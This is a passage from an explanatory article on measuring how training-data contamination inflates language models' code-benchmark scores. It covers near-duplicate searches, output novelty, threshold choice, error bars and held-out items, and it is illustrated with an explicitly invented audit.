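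Ratings from people avoid this problem. An evaluator can also use a model trained on different data, as Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) did in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*. They searched two open corpora for programs that matched the reference solutions of MBPP tasks. StarCoderBase solved 71.2% of the 104 tasks with a perfect match in its training data and 33.8% of the rest. CodeGen-NL, which was trained on the other corpus, solved 11.5% of the same 104 tasks, compared with 19.6% of the whole test.

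The 104 tasks were therefore not easier in general, so difficulty is unlikely to explain StarCoderBase's advantage on them. The comparison works well because only two of the 104 solutions also had a perfect match in CodeGen-NL's corpus. A suitable pair of models would be harder to find among those that train on much of the same web text.

Two levels of difficulty are also rather coarse, since the easy tasks with near-duplicates may be the easiest of the easy ones. A regression can use a finer scale. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) related success on programming-contest problems to their difficulty and to how often they appeared on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Among problems of the same difficulty, GPT-4 was more likely to solve those that appeared more often on GitHub, but only if they were older than its training cutoff. This is evidence that training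 on the problems helped, because popularity alone should have helped with the newer problems too.

### Why 64% may still be too high

The adjusted score assumes that the near-duplicates did not help the model solve the 80 tasks that have none. Spillover would make this assumption false. For example, training on versions of some murder mysteries helped Olmo 3 solve the others. If spillover raised the success rate on these 80 tasks by 6 points at both levels of difficulty, the model would have scored 58% without any near-duplicates. The evaluator could not tell from the table whether this had happened.

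Those 6 points reflect a real ability to solve new tasks of the same kind, but they could mislead someone who wants to predict the model's performance on other kinds of programming.

Missed near-duplicates can also inflate the 64%, because they leave familiar tasks in the supposedly unfamiliar group. This error could be substantial, since the judge used by Spiesberger and colleagues often missed training problems that were more general than the test problem. False matches matter less here because they remove tasks from the unfamiliar group, which makes the estimate less precise but biases it only if the removed tasks are unusually easy or hard for the model.

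### Is the task familiar, or the answer?

Next, the evaluator can compare the 140 correct answers with the training corpus. An answer counts as close if it is nearer to some training text than people's solutions to the same task usually are.

| | Close to a training text | No close text found |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar task (near-duplicate found) | 66 answers | 30 answers |
| New task (no near-duplicate found) | 14 answers | 30 answers |

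These labels help the evaluator decide which answers to read, but they do not establish how the model produced them. Davydov and colleagues also stress this limit in a revised version of their study, *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*.

Recall is most plausible for the 66 familiar answers to familiar tasks, but a short program may resemble its near-duplicate only because both use the standard method. If the answer repeats arbitrary details from the training document, such as an odd variable name or an unnecessary step, the model is unlikely to have produced it independently. The evaluator can also change a requirement of the task and see whether the model still gives the old solution.

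For the 30 familiar tasks with new answers, the model may have found its own solution or reworded one from its training data, so the evaluator should compare the methods in the answers, as well as the text, with those in the training data. Either way, the model may have learned how to approach the task from the near-duplicate, so these answers are only weak evidence of generalization.

The 14 familiar answers to new tasks are the easiest to misread, because sometimes a task has only one good answer. One MBPP task that Riddell and colleagues discuss asks for the closest number smaller than n, and the reference solution returns n − 1. Many programs contain that expression, so a correct answer will match the corpus even if the model has never trained on the task. The model still has to work out that the task requires n − 1. StarCoderBase failed to work this out, although its training data contained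 at least ten programs similar to the solution.

If people's solutions are just as close to the corpus, the closeness is weak evidence of recall. The evaluator should still read the matching documents, because some may contain a near-duplicate that the first search missed. If five of the 14 do, moving those tasks to the familiar group lowers the success rate on the remaining new tasks from 44 of 80 (55%) to 39 of 75 (52%).

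But this correction is biased against the model, because the evaluator has looked for missed near-duplicates only among tasks that the model solved. Some of the 36 failures may have near-duplicates too, and removing those tasks would raise the rate again. It is better to search for the reference solutions to all 80 tasks.

The 30 new answers to new tasks are the best evidence of generalization in the table. But this evidence depends on how well the searches find copies, and two searches with the same embedding model may miss the same disguised copy. A strong judge can also compare each answer with the closest programs, as in the Kaggle study by Bhushan and colleagues.

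Output novelty does not change the estimate of 64%. A model that gives the standard answer to a new task has solved it just as well as one that gives an unusual answer, so the evaluator should not deduct any of the 14 familiar answers without finding a near-duplicate of its task.

### What should the evaluator report?

A reader can interpret the 64% only if the evaluator reports how they obtained it. The entries below continue the invented audit.

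| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Reference corpus | All released pre-training and post-training data; the developer's licensed data were not available |
| Thresholds | The 100 closest texts for each task; a text counts as a near-duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the task |
| Human baseline | Two programmers' solutions to each task, compared with the corpus in the same way as the model's |
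| Uncertainty | Adjusted score 64% (95% interval 54% to 74%); adjusted gap 10 points (−3 to 23) |
| Control benchmark | Since the previous version, the model has gained 12 points on the main benchmark and 3 on a related one |

The threshold can change the result more than the choice of model does. If the evaluator counted only verbatim copies, perhaps 12 tasks would have one. If the model solved 11 of those, its score on the other 188 would be 69% (129 solved), and contamination would seem to matter little.

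Singh and colleagues compared four kinds of word matching on 13 benchmarks and found that no single threshold suited every benchmark. With the most lenient settings, they could flag up to about 90% of the items in some benchmarks as contaminated, yet find no significant benefit to the Pythia models. They therefore chose the threshold for each model and benchmark that gave the strongest statistical evidence of a benefit. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) took a similar approach, but it still classed 52% of Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, as contaminated and estimated almost no effect on the score.

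Choosing the threshold with the largest apparent benefit can mislead an evaluator if easy items have more matches, because that threshold may simply be the one that best separates easy items from hard ones. An evaluator can avoid this by fixing the main threshold in advance and also reporting results for a stricter and a looser one.

People's solutions provide a baseline for output novelty, but the evaluator also needs human judgments to check any model used as a judge. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking the judge on a representative sample. The sample should also be large enough to estimate agreement precisely. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), a judge's novelty ranking of 30 solutions had a correlation of 0.80 with the average ranking of five people, but with so few solutions,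 the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.9. Correlations between pairs of people were as low as 0.33, so a single person's ratings would have been a poor standard.

The intervals in the table follow from formulas that Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. For a success rate p on n tasks:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

95% interval = p ± 1.96 × standard error

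For the original 70% on 200 tasks, the standard error is 3.2 points and the interval runs from 64% to 76%. The adjusted score is less precise because it depends on only 80 tasks. Its standard error combines those of the two levels of difficulty, weighted by their shares of the benchmark:

√(0.6² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 30 + 0.4² × 0.4 × 0.6 / 50) = 0.052

The same approach gives a margin of about 13 points for the adjusted gap of 10 points, so the audit is consistent with near-duplicates providing a substantial benefit or none. If the proportions stayed the same, the evaluator would need about 340 tasks to reduce the margin to 10 points.

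Even these intervals may be too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual formulas can greatly understate uncertainty with fewer than a few hundred items, and the groups here have between 30 and 90. For 24 successes out of 30, the usual formula gives an interval of 66% to 94%, while the Wilson interval, a common alternative for small samples, gives 63% to 90%.

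Ten variants of one problem provide less information than ten separate problems. Many questions in DROP share a passage, and Miller found that accounting for these groups made the standard errors about three times as large. An evaluator should likewise group tasks that share a template or a near-duplicate.

Chance also affects each answer. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for analysing evaluations, the scores from two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Running each task several times reduces this noise. In an example by Miller with tasks of evenly spread difficulty, collecting four answers per task instead of one halves the variance of the score. Repeated answers do not replace additional tasks, because they cannot show how the model would do on problems outside the benchmark.

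The 64% figure still includes spillover, which the control benchmark helps account for. In the example, the gain on the related benchmark is much smaller, which suggests that much of the improvement is shallow.

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department, recommends keeping part of the main benchmark private and comparing a model's scores on the private and published items. Higher scores on the published items would suggest that the model benefited from having trained on those particular items. But a developer can also generate new training problems from the published items, and these may raise scores on the private items too. The post therefore says that evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion of the items to reduce this risk substantially.
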